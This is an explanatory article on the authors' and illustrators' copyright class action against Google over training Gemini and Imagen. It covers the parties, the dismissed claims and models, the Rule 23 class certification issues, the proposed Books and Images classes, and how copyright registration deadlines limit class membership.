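# The authors' and illustrators' class action against Google over training Gemini

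## What is the lawsuit, and where does it stand?

*In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation* is a lawsuit in the federal district court in San Jose, California. Eight writers and visual artists accuse Google of copying their books and pictures without permission to build its AI models, chiefly Gemini, which runs the chatbot of the same name. On 15 October 2025 they asked Judge Eumi K. Lee to let them also represent other owners of registered copyrights in books and images that Google used in the same way. They seek money for the whole group and a court order against further unlicensed copying. Judge Lee heard arguments on the request on 20 February 2026. No report of a decision had appeared by 5 December 2026.

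### The parties and their lawyers

Steve Almond, Burl Barer and Jill Leovy sue over books. Almond's books include *Candyfreak*, about American chocolate, and the novel *All the Secrets of the World*. Barer writes about crime, including *Murder in the Family* and *Mom Said Kill*, and Leovy, an investigative journalist, wrote *Ghettoside*. Sarah Andersen, Jessica Fink, Connie McLennan and Jingna Zhang sue over images. Andersen draws the *Sarah's Scribbles* cartoons, Fink draws the comic *Chester 5000 XYV*, McLennan illustrated *The Rainforest Grew All Around*, and Zhang is a photographer. Hope Larson, who writes and draws graphic novels such as *All Summer Long*, sues over both. These descriptions come from the *Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2024), which had ten plaintiffs. All but the writer Kirsten Hubbard and the illustrator Mike Lemos now ask to represent the class.

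Google LLC is the only remaining defendant. In September 2025, Judge Lee dismissed all claims against its parent company, Alphabet, and the claims over ten of Google's models, as Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reported. The claims over Gemini stayed in the case.

Joseph Saveri of the Joseph Saveri Law Firm and Lesley Weaver of Bleichmar Fonti & Auld are the plaintiffs' interim lead lawyers. They want the judge to appoint them permanently to lead for the class, alongside Brian Clark of Lockridge Grindal Nauen and Ryan Clarkson of the Clarkson Law Firm. David Kramer of Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati represents Google.

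### Training, copying and fair use

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, until its output becomes useful. For text, engineers feed the model passages from a huge collection of documents. The model predicts the next word or fragment of a word, and software adjusts the parameters to make the true continuation slightly more probable. Imagen, Google's picture generator, is a diffusion model and learns differently. Software adds random noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to remove the noise, using the caption as a guide. Both methods need enormous quantities of data. The plaintiffs say that the training data for Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini, contained 1.56 trillion words, and that LAION-5B, a collection of 5.8 billion captioned images, is a likely source of Imagen's training data.

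Training a model on a book requires a copy of the book, and copyright law reserves the right to make copies to the copyright owner. In their *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Class Certification* (2025), the eight plaintiffs divide Google's work into five stages: acquiring the data, processing it, pretraining the model, evaluating it, and fine-tuning it. Pretraining is the long first round of training, in which a model may pass through a whole dataset several times. The plaintiffs allege that Google used copyrighted works without a license at every stage, and they count each use as a violation.

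The plaintiffs' earlier complaint also alleged that training leaves a permanent copy of each work inside the model's parameters. This is harder to prove than the copying of a file, since a picture may have helped set millions of parameters without anyone being able to identify it in them. The request for class certification does not depend on this allegation, because the plaintiffs can base their case on the copies Google made while developing the model.

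A plaintiff who sues for copyright infringement must prove that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of the work. The Supreme Court set out these two elements in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991). The plaintiff does not have to prove intent, so a company that copied in good faith is still liable, although a court may award more if the company is found to have known it was infringing.

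For the second element, the December 2024 complaint relied on inference. The plaintiffs found the authors' books on websites such as Z-Library, a distributor of pirated books, and alleged that C4 and Infiniset, two datasets that Google used, drew on those sites. For the artists, they searched LAION-400M, a smaller collection within LAION-5B. The inference from website to dataset is weak because a book can be on a website without being in a dataset drawn from it. The plaintiffs have since turned to samples of Google's own training data.

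The plaintiffs expect Google's main defence to be fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. Courts judge fair use by four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much of the work the copier used, and the effect on the work's market.

### What a class action is, and why certification matters so much

A class action lets a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in a defined group, and the result binds the whole group whether the plaintiffs win or lose. Because most members never appear in court, a judge must certify the class under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure before the plaintiffs can represent it. The judge must conduct what the Supreme Court calls a "rigorous analysis", and the plaintiffs must show that they more likely than not meet the rule's conditions. Certification does not decide whether Google infringed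 anything. Until a judge grants it, the class is only proposed and the eight named plaintiffs represent only themselves.

Rule 23(a) sets four conditions for every class:

- Numerosity: the group is too large for all its members to join the suit as individual parties. Courts in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes California, generally accept forty members as enough.
- Commonality: at least one significant question has the same answer for everyone, and that answer settles something central to each member's claim. Whether Google copied works for training without permission is the plaintiffs' leading candidate.
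- Typicality: the named plaintiffs' claims resemble those of the other members and arise from the same conduct.
- Adequacy: the named plaintiffs and their lawyers have no conflict of interest with the group and will pursue the case vigorously.

A class must also fit one of the types in Rule 23(b), and the plaintiffs have asked for two.

A damages class, under Rule 23(b)(3), seeks money, and its members may opt out and sue alone. It must pass two further tests. Common questions must predominate over questions particular to each member, and a class action must be superior to the other ways of resolving the dispute. Predominance is much harder to meet than commonality, which requires only one shared question. For predominance, the judge must weigh the shared questions against all the separate ones, such as who owns a given book or whether its owner had already given Google a licence.

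An injunction class, under Rule 23(b)(2), seeks one court order that applies to all members alike. The plaintiffs must show that Google acted on grounds that apply to the group as a whole. They need not show predominance, and members have no automatic right to leave the class. The plaintiffs want an order barring Google from training on class members' works without a licence. If both requests fail, they ask Judge Lee to at least certify particular issues for common decision, including the elements of the copyright claim.

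The choice affects how much Google could owe. Copyright law lets an owner claim statutory damages without proving actual loss, up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. The December 2024 complaint listed at least 23 works for the eight remaining plaintiffs. If they won the maximum for every one of them, Google would owe about $3.45 million. That is roughly five minutes of Alphabet's revenue, based on the quarterly figure of $88.3 billion that the plaintiffs quoted from October 2024. But the plaintiffs say Google copied millions of works, and at that scale even a small sum per work would be a serious liability.

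Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is the only AI company so far to have faced a certified class of book owners. Judge William Alsup, who sits in the same district as Judge Lee, certified the class in a case over millions of books downloaded from pirate libraries, according to JURIST's *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training piracy*. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, and a federal judge gave the agreement final approval in July 2026, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. The settlement shows how much a defendant may pay after a class is certified and before a jury sets damages, but a single settlement in a piracy case doesn't determine what Google would pay.

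For a person with one or two registered works, certification may also decide whether there is a case at all. The plaintiffs argue that fighting Google over complicated technical evidence would cost such a person more than they could recover, and they cite Judge Alsup's remark about the Anthropic case that without a class "there will likely be no action at all". Google (2026), in a court filing of 14 July, countered that rightsholders have a "realistic alternative" in suits of their own, citing one that two publishers, Hachette Book Group and Cengage Learning, had just filed. That suit is good evidence about large publishers but much weaker evidence about Fink, for whom the complaint listed a single comic. It is also a proposed class action, so it hardly shows that rightsholders are content to sue one at a time.

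### From the first complaint to December 2026

The main steps so far are these.

- 11 July 2023: the first complaint. Google counts six complaints in the years that followed, the original included.
- 20 December 2024: the consolidated complaint, which combined the 2023 case with a second one from 2024.
- 21 April 2025: Judge Lee struck out the plaintiffs' first class definition as "fail-safe", meaning that only people who would win the case could belong to it, and allowed them to write another. The date is in the case history on Law360's *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation* page.
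- 11 September 2025: the ruling that removed Alphabet and ten models.
- 15 October 2025: the motion for class certification. Google's answer was due on 19 November and the plaintiffs' reply on 29 December, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee allows provisional sealing of exhibits for class certification* (2025), a post on a blog that follows the AI copyright suits.
- 15 January 2026: Hachette and Cengage asked to intervene, that is, to enter the case as parties. Judge Lee postponed the certification hearing, then due on 4 February, so that both sides could finish their briefs on the publishers' request.
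- 19 February 2026: the same blog, in *Will Judge Lee certify a class action v. Google in AI suit?* (2026), reported that the judge had stayed discovery, the exchange of evidence between the parties, until she decides on certification.
- 20 February 2026: the hearing.
- 10 July 2026: the two publishers filed their own proposed class action in New York and set about withdrawing from the California case.
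- 28 September 2026: seven textbook authors asked to intervene and lead a subclass of their own.

The plaintiffs filed their motion for a class four months before the February hearing, and the written arguments were complete by the time it took place. It was the second motion of its kind in the copyright suits against AI companies, after the one against Anthropic. News coverage of the hearing can leave the impression that the plaintiffs first asked for a class that day. Courthouse News Service's *Authors, illustrators push for copyright owner class in case against Google AI* (2026), for instance, opened with a group of authors and illustrators making the request "Friday".

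The hearing that Friday in San Jose lasted four hours and covered more than certification. A lawyer for the publishers argued for their right to join the case. The judge also considered Google's request for sanctions, which alleged that the plaintiffs had widened their proposed class without first conferring with the other side, as her standing orders require. About a week earlier, she had told the plaintiffs to state exactly which classes they wanted. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee instructs Plaintiffs in AI copyright suit v. Google* (2026) attributes that instruction to class definitions that had shifted over the course of the case. The judge made no rulings from the bench.

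The stay of discovery is weak evidence for or against Google, though just before the hearing the blog raised the possibility that it was a good sign for the company. A judge who plans to refuse a class has reason to spare the parties further expense, but so does a judge who plans to redefine one, because the class definition determines which evidence the parties still need.

Since then Judge Lee has dealt with side issues, letting the publishers withdraw and refusing Google's demand that they pay its legal fees. The New York suit remains before another judge, Loretta Preska. She heard argument on 8 October on Google's request to move it to California and reserved her decision, according to PayAuthors' *Judge hears argument on Google's bid to move the publishers' Gemini suit* (2026), an item from a news service on AI copyright cases.

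The last dated filings that bear directly on the status of the certification motion are from 19 October 2026, when both sides opposed the textbook authors' request. PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors' bid* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lead lawyers suggested Judge Lee either refuse the request for now or wait until 60 days after she rules on certification, which implies that she had not yet ruled. The evidence for the following weeks is less direct. The list of posts on the case at the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World still showed no certification decision on 5 December 2026. A blog is less reliable than a court docket, but this one has reported much smaller orders in the case.

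Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Amended scheduling order in In re Google Gen AI Litigation* (2025) gave 11 September 2026 as the last day for hearing motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide claims without a trial, and 19 January 2027 as the start of the trial. Judge Lee approved those dates before she stayed discovery. She is due to hear the textbook authors on 6 January, less than two weeks before the old trial date, and the class is still undecided, so a trial that month looks very unlikely.

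## Which claims and which Google models are still in the case?

The only remaining claim is that Google LLC directly infringed copyright by copying the plaintiffs' works to develop its AI models. Judge Lee has let it proceed for six Google products. When the suit began in July 2023, it covered far more than copyright, but the plaintiffs dropped much of it.

### The 2023 complaint

On 11 July 2023, eight people who gave only their initials sued Google LLC, its parent Alphabet and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI*, they included a best-selling author and investigative journalist, an actor and a professor, and the others were users of Google's services. The author, J.L., later sued under the name Jill Leovy, and the case became *Leovy v. Google*.

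The plaintiffs accused Google of "secretly stealing" everything that hundreds of millions of Americans had ever made and shared online. Fortune (2023) called the claims extremely broad. The plaintiffs alleged copyright infringement, unfair competition, breaches of privacy and violations of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law on copyright in digital works. Mealey's *Google Accused Of Stealing Data From Gmail Accounts To Train AI Chatbot* (2023) reported their allegation that Google had trained its chatbot on private messages in their Gmail accounts. Akin Gump's *Class Action Suit Challenges Google Data Scraping and AI Use* (2023) put the alleged damages at nearly $5 billion. The claims covered Bard, Imagen, the music generator MusicLM and the then-unreleased Gemini, among other products.

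This breadth made the case hard to run, because a Gmail user worried about private messages and a journalist with a registered book have different grievances, governed by different laws.

In September 2023 the plaintiffs dropped Alphabet and DeepMind, according to Knowing Machines' *J.L. v. Alphabet*. The next month, Google asked the court to dismiss the rest of the case, saying the plaintiffs wanted to "take a sledgehammer" to generative AI. The plaintiffs rewrote the complaint, and in February 2024 Google replied that they "have only made things worse". Both remarks appear in the case history on Law360's *J. L. et al v. Alphabet Inc. et al* page.

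Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who then had the case, dismissed the amended complaint on 6 June 2024 (Konnath, 2024, *Google Gets Tweaked AI Data-Scraping Complaint Axed*) and gave the plaintiffs 21 days to write another. In the reasons quoted by Chat GPT Is Eating the World in *Judge grants Google's motion to dismiss complaint of Jill Leovy*, she relied on concerns that another judge, Vince Chhabria, had raised when he dismissed *Cousart v. OpenAI*, a similar suit with some of the same plaintiffs and lawyers. She did not go through the claims one by one, so she said little about whether training on copyrighted work is lawful.

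### The artists' suit and the merger

A group of visual artists had already filed a second, much narrower suit, *Zhang v. Google*, on 26 April 2024, according to Law360's *Zhang et al v. Google LLC et al* page. They sued Google and Alphabet for copyright infringement over the training of Imagen. The court joined the two cases in November 2024, according to Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Google LLC and Alphabet Inc. Accused of Copyright Infringement*. Law360 still lists the merged case under "Other Fraud", a category left over from the first suit.

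In their joint complaint of 20 December 2024, the ten plaintiffs followed the artists' approach and kept only two claims, direct infringement by Google and vicarious infringement by Alphabet. They left out the claims based on privacy, unfair competition and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The complaint made Alphabet a defendant again, fifteen months after Leovy's side had dropped it.

The works at issue had also changed. In its post on the June 2024 dismissal, Chat GPT Is Eating the World described Leovy's suit as being about social media posts and said that no book authors were suing Google. Six months later, books made up half the case. Registered books and pictures are better suited to a class action than scraped posts, because each has an owner on record and can qualify for statutory damages.

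### How the plaintiffs tied their works to the models

Google had not published a list of the works it trained on, so the plaintiffs needed a chain of evidence linking each work to a model. The *Consolidated Class Action Complaint* sets out one chain for text and another for images.

The chain of text datasets starts with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages collected since 2008. In 2020 Google filtered it to make C4. Google included C4 in Infiniset, the dataset it used to train LaMDA, a language model for conversation. C4 made up 12.5 per cent of Infiniset's 1.56 trillion words, or roughly 195 billion. Half of Infiniset was dialogue from public forums, and the rest was code, Wikipedia and other web documents. The plaintiffs cited Google's 2022 paper, *LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications*, for Infiniset's size. Google built Bard on LaMDA, and Bard became Gemini.

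The plaintiffs used a 2023 *Washington Post* investigation of the websites in C4 to show that it contained books. The newspaper found b-ok.org, an address of the shadow library Z-Library, and at least 27 other sites that the US government had identified as markets for piracy and counterfeits. The plaintiffs also said that Scribd, a subscription library of e-books and audiobooks, was the third-largest site in C4. They cited Google's research papers on two other language models, PaLM and GLaM, as evidence that books were a large and vital part of those models' training data.

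Google's use of C4 is well documented for LaMDA and Bard, but the evidence for Gemini is much weaker. Early in the complaint, the plaintiffs wrote that Google "admits" using C4 to train Gemini. In the detailed allegations, they alleged this only "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they expect to prove but cannot yet show.

The chain of evidence for images is shorter and, for the first version of Imagen, stronger. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the paper that introduced Imagen, says that Google's researchers trained the model on LAION-400M, a public dataset of about 400 million captioned images from the German organisation LAION. The dataset contains captions, web addresses and other details but not the pictures themselves, so anyone training on it must first download them, usually with a tool called img2dataset.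 The plaintiffs could therefore argue that Google must have copied every picture it used at least once before training began. Artists could also look for their own work in the dataset with an online search tool.

The plaintiffs relied on inference for Imagen 2 and Imagen 3. Google did not describe Imagen 2's training data in any detail when it released the model in December 2023. The plaintiffs argued that Google had probably used the larger LAION-5B. They pointed out that Google had hired Romain Beaumont, a chief architect at LAION, and that he had built a model for rating the beauty of images before Google described a similar one in Imagen 2. This evidence is suggestive, but Google could have hired Beaumont without using LAION-5B.

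Some of these gaps matter less for now. Google said in a filing of 16 September 2025 that it had agreed not to dispute, for class certification only, that the plaintiffs' works were in its training data (Google, 2025). It can still contest this at trial.

### Judge Lee's ruling of September 2025

Google asked Judge Lee to dismiss the new complaint in January 2025. The plaintiffs answered in February that Google was disputing "marginal issues" that other technology companies had not raised in similar suits, according to Law360. At a hearing on 23 April, the judge discussed a tentative ruling that she had emailed to the parties but not published. Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported that she was inclined to dismiss some of the claims, and she did so on 11 September.

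At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they support a plausible claim. Judge Lee found that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged infringement for six of sixteen products: PaLM, GLaM, LaMDA, Bard, Gemini and Imagen.

She dismissed the claims over the other ten:

- Codey, which writes computer code
- Chirp, for speech
- Veo, for video
- MedLM, for medicine
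- LearnLM, for education
- SecLM, for computer security
- Gemma, a family of models that anyone can download, and its variants CodeGemma, RecurrentGemma and PaliGemma

The plaintiffs had mentioned these ten models only once, in a list that seemed to the judge to include "every generative AI model" Google had made. They gave no facts about the models and did not allege that any of their works were in the datasets Google used to develop them. Law360's *Artists Want Google To Produce AI Datasets In Copyright Suit* (2025) quotes that part of the ruling.

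Judge Lee's reason for dropping the ten products also suggests why the six survived. For the six, the plaintiffs had named datasets or cited Google's papers. Because the judge must assume that the alleged facts are true, even an incomplete chain of them can be plausible. The ruling therefore doesn't indicate that the plaintiffs will prove their case over Gemini. Judge Lee also did not find that Google had trained Veo or Gemma lawfully.

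The court dismissed Alphabet on a separate issue, vicarious liability. A company is vicariously liable for someone else's infringement if it has a direct financial interest in the infringement and the legal right and practical ability to limit it. The plaintiffs argued that Alphabet met this test because it shared a chief executive, Sundar Pichai, with Google, set the group's AI strategy and could have imposed copyright safeguards. They also cited its part in merging two research divisions, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023.

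Judge Lee held that this described an ordinary parent company. *IP Hot Topic Vicarious Liability and AI Alphabet's Exit Highlights Corporate Shields*, an analysis by the law firm Sterne Kessler, reports that she found the plaintiffs had alleged no facts to show that Alphabet helped choose the datasets or train the models, or that it had the technical means to detect and stop the copying. Earlier vicarious liability cases, such as the one against the music-sharing service Napster, often depended on whether the operator of an online service could detect and stop infringement. She also found no basis in the Copyright Act or past cases for holding a parent liable merely because it owns the infringer.

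Judge Lee wanted evidence of a closer connection between Alphabet and the copying than a parent company's power to order its subsidiary to stop. Losing Alphabet as a defendant does little harm to the plaintiffs' case, because Google LLC remains liable for whatever it copied.

The judge made both dismissals "with prejudice", so the plaintiffs cannot bring those claims again, and she denied the rest of Google's motion, according to Mealey's *Google AI Copyright Case Proceeds As Court Preps For AI Metadata* (2025). The plaintiffs had already had several chances to fix their complaint, and she considered another attempt futile. They had to file an amended complaint within 14 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States Northern District Court of California granted partial motion to dismiss* (2025), but they could not use it to restore the dismissed claims. She has not certified a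 class, so the dismissals bind only the plaintiffs who were before her, and another copyright owner could still sue over Veo.

### From six products to the at-issue models

The plaintiffs filed their certification motion five weeks after the ruling. In it, they describe the case as "a single claim of violation of copyright law". Their list of the models at issue differs slightly from Judge Lee's list of products.

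| Product | What it is | September 2025 ruling | Proposed class |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Language model for conversation | Claim proceeds | Books |
| GLaM | Language model | Claim proceeds | Books |
| PaLM | Language model | Claim proceeds | Books |
| ULM/PaLM 2 | Successor to PaLM | Not on the list | Books |
| Bard | Chatbot, later renamed Gemini | Claim proceeds | Not named |
| Gemini | Models for text, images and other media | Claim proceeds | Books and images |
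| Imagen | Picture generator | Claim proceeds | Books and images |
| Codey, Veo, Gemma and seven others | Mostly specialised models | Claim dismissed | Not named |

Bard's absence probably makes no practical difference. The motion covers "base models" (models as they stand after pretraining), and Bard was a chatbot that ran on such models, first LaMDA and then, from 2023, PaLM 2. If the plaintiffs can pursue claims over both models, they can challenge the training behind Bard.

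PaLM 2's place in the case is more doubtful because Judge Lee did not name it. The plaintiffs can argue that it is a version of PaLM, or that it belongs in the case as the model inside Bard. Google can answer that PaLM 2 is a separate model with its own training data, and that the judge required allegations about each model's data.

The two sides also disagree about which acts the remaining claim covers. In an October 2025 dispute over datasets, Google argued that the case concerns only pretraining, while the plaintiffs said it covers everything from acquiring the data to fine-tuning. The December 2024 complaint supports the plaintiffs on the earlier steps, since it alleged that copying works "when assembling training datasets" was infringement. But that wording is a poor fit for data that Google collected and never used for training. The *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Class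 Certification* proposes a books class covering works that Google "downloaded and/or ingested" to develop its models, which comes closer to covering downloading alone.

### What "or their descendants" adds

Both proposed classes cover works that Google used to develop the at-issue models "or their descendants", but the class definitions do not explain what counts as a descendant. This matters most for Gemini, because Google keeps releasing new versions. In December 2024 the plaintiffs defined Gemini as Bard and the versions up to Gemini 2.0. Google released Gemini 2.5 in March 2025 and Gemini 3 that November, a month after the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the classes.

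On a narrow reading, a descendant is a model that Google made by further training one of the named base models, such as a version of Gemini 2.0 fine-tuned for a particular task. Including these models would add few works to the case, because only the data for the extra training is new.

A broader reading covers every later generation of the same family, even one that Google pretrained from scratch. An author whose book Google first used for Gemini 3 would then belong to the class, and the class could keep growing with each release. The plaintiffs would have good reason to want this reading, since an injunction limited to Gemini 2.0 and earlier models would do little about the models Google now sells. But Google may have trained a new generation on new data, obtained under different licences, and the plaintiffs would need evidence about that data.

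The September ruling makes the broad reading harder to defend. Judge Lee rejected claims over models about which the plaintiffs had alleged no facts, and a later Gemini model raises the same problem unless the plaintiffs can show what Google trained it on. Even the narrow reading could conflict with her order. Google introduced LearnLM, one of the ten dismissed products, as a family of models based on Gemini and fine-tuned for learning, which makes it a descendant in the ordinary sense. If Judge Lee keeps the phrase, she will probably have to say that it does not bring LearnLM back into the case.

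## Who would belong to the class?

Under the plaintiffs' October 2025 proposal, the class would consist of people and companies that own copyrights in books or two-dimensional images that Google used to develop one of the models at issue. They would also need to have registered those copyrights in time. Judge Lee struck an earlier version of the class as fail-safe, meaning that membership depended on whether a person had a valid claim. Google has asked her to throw out the class claims because the plaintiffs changed the definition again.

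### The class Judge Lee struck

The *Consolidated Class Action Complaint* of December 2024 proposed a single class for every kind of work. Members had to live or be based in the United States and own a valid copyright registration that they held before Google used the work. Google must also have "infringed" their rights "without license or authorization" to train its generative AI models. The class period began on 1 January 2017, but the plaintiffs suspected that the copying had started earlier and reserved the right to move the date back.

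Google objected the next month that this was a fail-safe class, one whose members could win but could not be bound by a loss. If Google trained on two writers' novels and a jury found that the training was fair use, Google would have infringed neither writer's rights. Neither would then belong to the class, so the verdict would not bind them and both could sue again over the same copying. If the jury found against Google, both writers would belong to the class and could collect.

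The definition also made it impossible to identify the class members before the trial, because membership depended on whose rights Google had infringed. Members of a damages class must receive notice of the case and a chance to leave before then. Chat GPT Is Eating the World quotes Google's argument at length in *Google files motion to strike plaintiffs' broad class allegations* (2025). Google relied on *Olean Wholesale Grocery Cooperative v. Bumble Bee Foods* (2022), in which the Ninth Circuit said a court may not create a fail-safe class. Google also accused the plaintiffs of trying to "wave away" questions particular to each owner. For instance, limiting the class to unlicensed works makes licensing look settled, when the parties would still have to check licences one by one.

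Judge Lee agreed on 21 April 2025. She held that under this definition the court "cannot determine who is a member of the class" in advance, according to MLex's *US judge grants Google motion to strike class allegations* (2025). But she let the plaintiffs amend their complaint and pointed them to wording they had proposed in earlier agreements with Google. That wording covered every US-based person or organisation that owned a US copyright in "any work" Google used to train its generative AI models during the class period. She called the wording appropriate because ownership and use are "objective criteria", in the passage quoted by Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee strikes fail-safe class allegations v. Google in AI lawsuit*.

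Under the new wording, both novelists belong to the class whatever the jury decides. So does a writer who gave Google a licence, though that writer would lose. Google challenged this version too, but Judge Lee found the objection premature, as Mealey's *Judge Strikes Class Claims From Google AI Copyright Suit, Allows Amendment* (2025) reported. She had cured the fail-safe defect without deciding whether to certify the class.

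The corrected April wording made the class enormous, because copyright in the United States arises automatically when someone writes, draws or photographs something original. The class now included almost any American whose blog post or holiday photograph Google had used for training. Most of those people could not have sued on their own, because section 411(a) of the Copyright Act generally requires the owner of an American work to register it before suing.

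### The October 2025 proposal

Six months later, the *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Class Certification* replaced the single class with a Books Class and an Images Class.

The Books Class covers the legal and beneficial owners of registered copyrights in any work with an International Standard Book Number (ISBN), the number publishers use to identify an edition of a book. Google must have "downloaded and/or ingested" the work to develop one of the models at issue or their descendants. The ISBN requirement excludes newspaper articles, blog posts and self-published e-books sold without a number. Textbooks usually have an ISBN, and the plaintiffs' lawyers argued in October 2026 that textbook copyright owners already belong to the class, according to PayAuthors. Because the class includes beneficial owners, both the publisher that holds a book's copyright and the author who earns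 royalties from it can belong.

The plaintiffs also proposed three subclasses of books, according to how Google obtained them:

- Two subclasses cover books that Google acquired through particular sources. The public version of the motion blacks out the names of both the subclasses and the sources.
- The Pirated Books Subclass covers books with "URL provenance from Shadow Libraries", meaning that the web address linked to Google's copy is that of a pirate site. The motion mentions LibGen and Z-Library but gives no complete list of shadow libraries, so Judge Lee would need one to fix the subclass's limits.

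Dividing the books by source would let the judge certify one group and refuse another. The division would also help if a jury excused Google's use of some copies but not of pirated ones. The subclasses may overlap, since Google could have obtained the same novel from more than one source. They also require Google to have used the book, so a book that Google downloaded for Gemini but left out of the training data could belong to the Books Class without belonging to any subclass.

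The Images Class covers registered drawings, paintings, photographs and other two-dimensional images, "whether analog or digital". It is limited to works Google used for Imagen and Gemini, since the other models at issue are language models. The Books Class definition lists its models with "or", but the Images Class definition uses "Imagen and Gemini". Read literally, that wording would exclude a photograph that Google used only for Imagen. The plaintiffs almost certainly mean either model, and Judge Lee could fix this by changing one word.

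Both classes exclude works covered by "express and restricted" licences that allow Google to use them for AI and machine learning. An author who licensed one book this way could still belong because of another. The exclusion does not cover the broad terms that people accept when they upload material to Google's services, though Google says those terms already gave it permission. An owner bound by them would stay in the class and could lose, so the exclusion does not make the class fail-safe again.

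The plaintiffs also exclude Google, Alphabet and their affiliates, along with their officers, directors, employees and agents. They exclude the judges in the case, their staff and their immediate families, as well as Google's "co-conspirators", whom the definition does not identify.

The table compares the three versions.

| | December 2024 complaint | Wording approved in April 2025 | October 2025 motion |
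|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Any registered work | Any copyrighted work | Books with an ISBN, and two-dimensional images |
| Members | US-based owners of valid registrations | US-based copyright owners | Legal and beneficial owners, with no US residence requirement |
| Registration | Before Google's use | Not required | Within set time limits |
| What Google did | Infringed the owner's rights to train its models | Used the work to train its models | Downloaded or ingested the book, or used the image, to develop its models |
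| Licensed works | Excluded | Included | Excluded only if the licence expressly covers AI |
| Models | Google's generative AI models | Google's generative AI models | Six named models or their descendants for books, two for images |
| Dates of copying | From 1 January 2017 | During the class period | No dates given |

### Why the date of registration matters

The October definition sets the same time limits on registration for both classes. One of its phrases, "within five years of the work's publication before being trained on by Google", is missing an "and", but on the most natural reading a work can qualify in either of two ways:

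- The owner registered it within five years of publication and before Google trained on it.
- The owner registered it within three months of publication, even if Google had already trained on it.

These limits come from two sections of the Copyright Act. Under section 410(c), if the owner registered a work within five years of first publication, the registration certificate is prima facie evidence that the copyright is valid and that the facts on the certificate are true. This means the court accepts these points unless the other side produces evidence against them. For later registrations, the judge decides how much weight the certificate deserves. The five-year limit helps the plaintiffs argue that they can prove ownership and validity from public records, without a separate dispute over every certificate.

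Under section 412, an owner generally cannot recover statutory damages or legal fees for an infringement that began before registration. An exception covers published works registered within three months of publication, which protects an author whose book is copied in its first weeks on sale. The plaintiffs cite only section 410(c) in their motion, but the rest of their wording closely follows section 412. Without that wording, the class would include people who could not claim the statutory damages the plaintiffs want for every member.

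Three invented examples show how the limits work. Suppose Google first trained on all three works in June 2021.

A novelist published a book in March 2019 and registered it that May. The novel has an ISBN, and Google had no AI licence for it. The novelist belongs to the Books Class because the registration came within three months of publication and two years before the training.

An illustrator who posted a drawing online in 2018 and never registered its copyright could have joined under the April 2025 wording but is outside the Images Class. The illustrator still owns the copyright and would not be bound if the class lost. After registering, they could sue Google for actual losses and a share of its profits, subject to the time limit for suing, but could not claim statutory damages for the 2021 training.

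Suppose a historian published a book in January 2020, and registered it in September 2021, after Google had trained on it. The registration came within five years of publication, so under section 410(c) the certificate is prima facie evidence that the copyright is valid. But the book is outside the class because the historian registered it after the training and more than three months after publication. If the book had instead come out in July 2021, after Google trained on an advance copy, the September registration would have been early enough because it came within three months of publication.

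The historian's position is less clear if Google used the book again for a newer model in 2023. The book was registered by then, but it is unclear from the definition whether "before being trained on" means before the first training or before any later one. In *Derek Andrew v. Poof Apparel* (2008), the Ninth Circuit treated a series of infringements of the same kind as one continuing infringement that starts with the first act. Google could cite that case to argue that the 2023 training continued the 2021 training. The plaintiffs, who count each use as a separate violation, could answer that building a new model from scratch is a new infringement. Google's argument is the safer guide to who belongs to the class, because *Derek Andrew* is about section 412 itself.

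The limits also leave out some owners with strong claims. An author who published a book in 2008 and registered it in 2015, years before any of this training, can claim statutory damages under section 412, but the five-year limit excludes that author. The plaintiffs gave up these claims so they could rely on certificates that are easier to use as common proof.

The plaintiffs use the same definitions for the injunction class, where this trade makes much less sense. Section 412 does not bar an injunction, and the historian has as much reason as the novelist to want Google to stop. Judge Lee could adopt a wider definition for this class, though the plaintiffs have not asked for one in their motion.

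For many works, the registration limits also require proof of when Google trained on them, as well as proof that it did. This should be easy for books registered before 2017 if the training started no earlier than the class period in the original complaint. It would be harder for works registered while Google was already training its models. The methods for finding works in Google's data would therefore have to produce training dates as well as titles.

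A book usually has its publication date printed in it, but an image's publication date can be uncertain because courts have disagreed about whether posting a picture online counts as publication under the Copyright Act. At the February 2026 hearing, Google's lawyer David Kramer said that Sarah Andersen had published work on Twitter before registering it, according to Courthouse News Service. A work registered after publication can still belong to the class. But if the Twitter post counts as publication, the three-month and five-year periods run from the day of the post, not from the day a collection of the drawings reached bookshops.

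### The fight over the changed definition

Google answered the October proposal with a motion for sanctions on 20 November 2025. It accused the plaintiffs of "class-litigation-by-ambush" and said their two new classes and three new subclasses differed "wildly" from the complaint, as Bloomberg Law's *Google Asks to Strike Class Allegations from AI Copyright Suit* (2025) reported. Google asked Judge Lee to penalize what it called a "midnight switch" by striking the class allegations with prejudice, according to Mealey's *Google Accuses AI Copyright Plaintiffs Of 'Litigation-By-Ambush'* (2025). If the judge agreed, the eight plaintiffs could not propose another class and could pursue only their own claims.

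The November accusation was the second time Google had said the plaintiffs surprised it. In the January 2025 motion quoted by Chat GPT Is Eating the World, Google said the plaintiffs had introduced the fail-safe definition despite an order to confer with it before amending their complaint.

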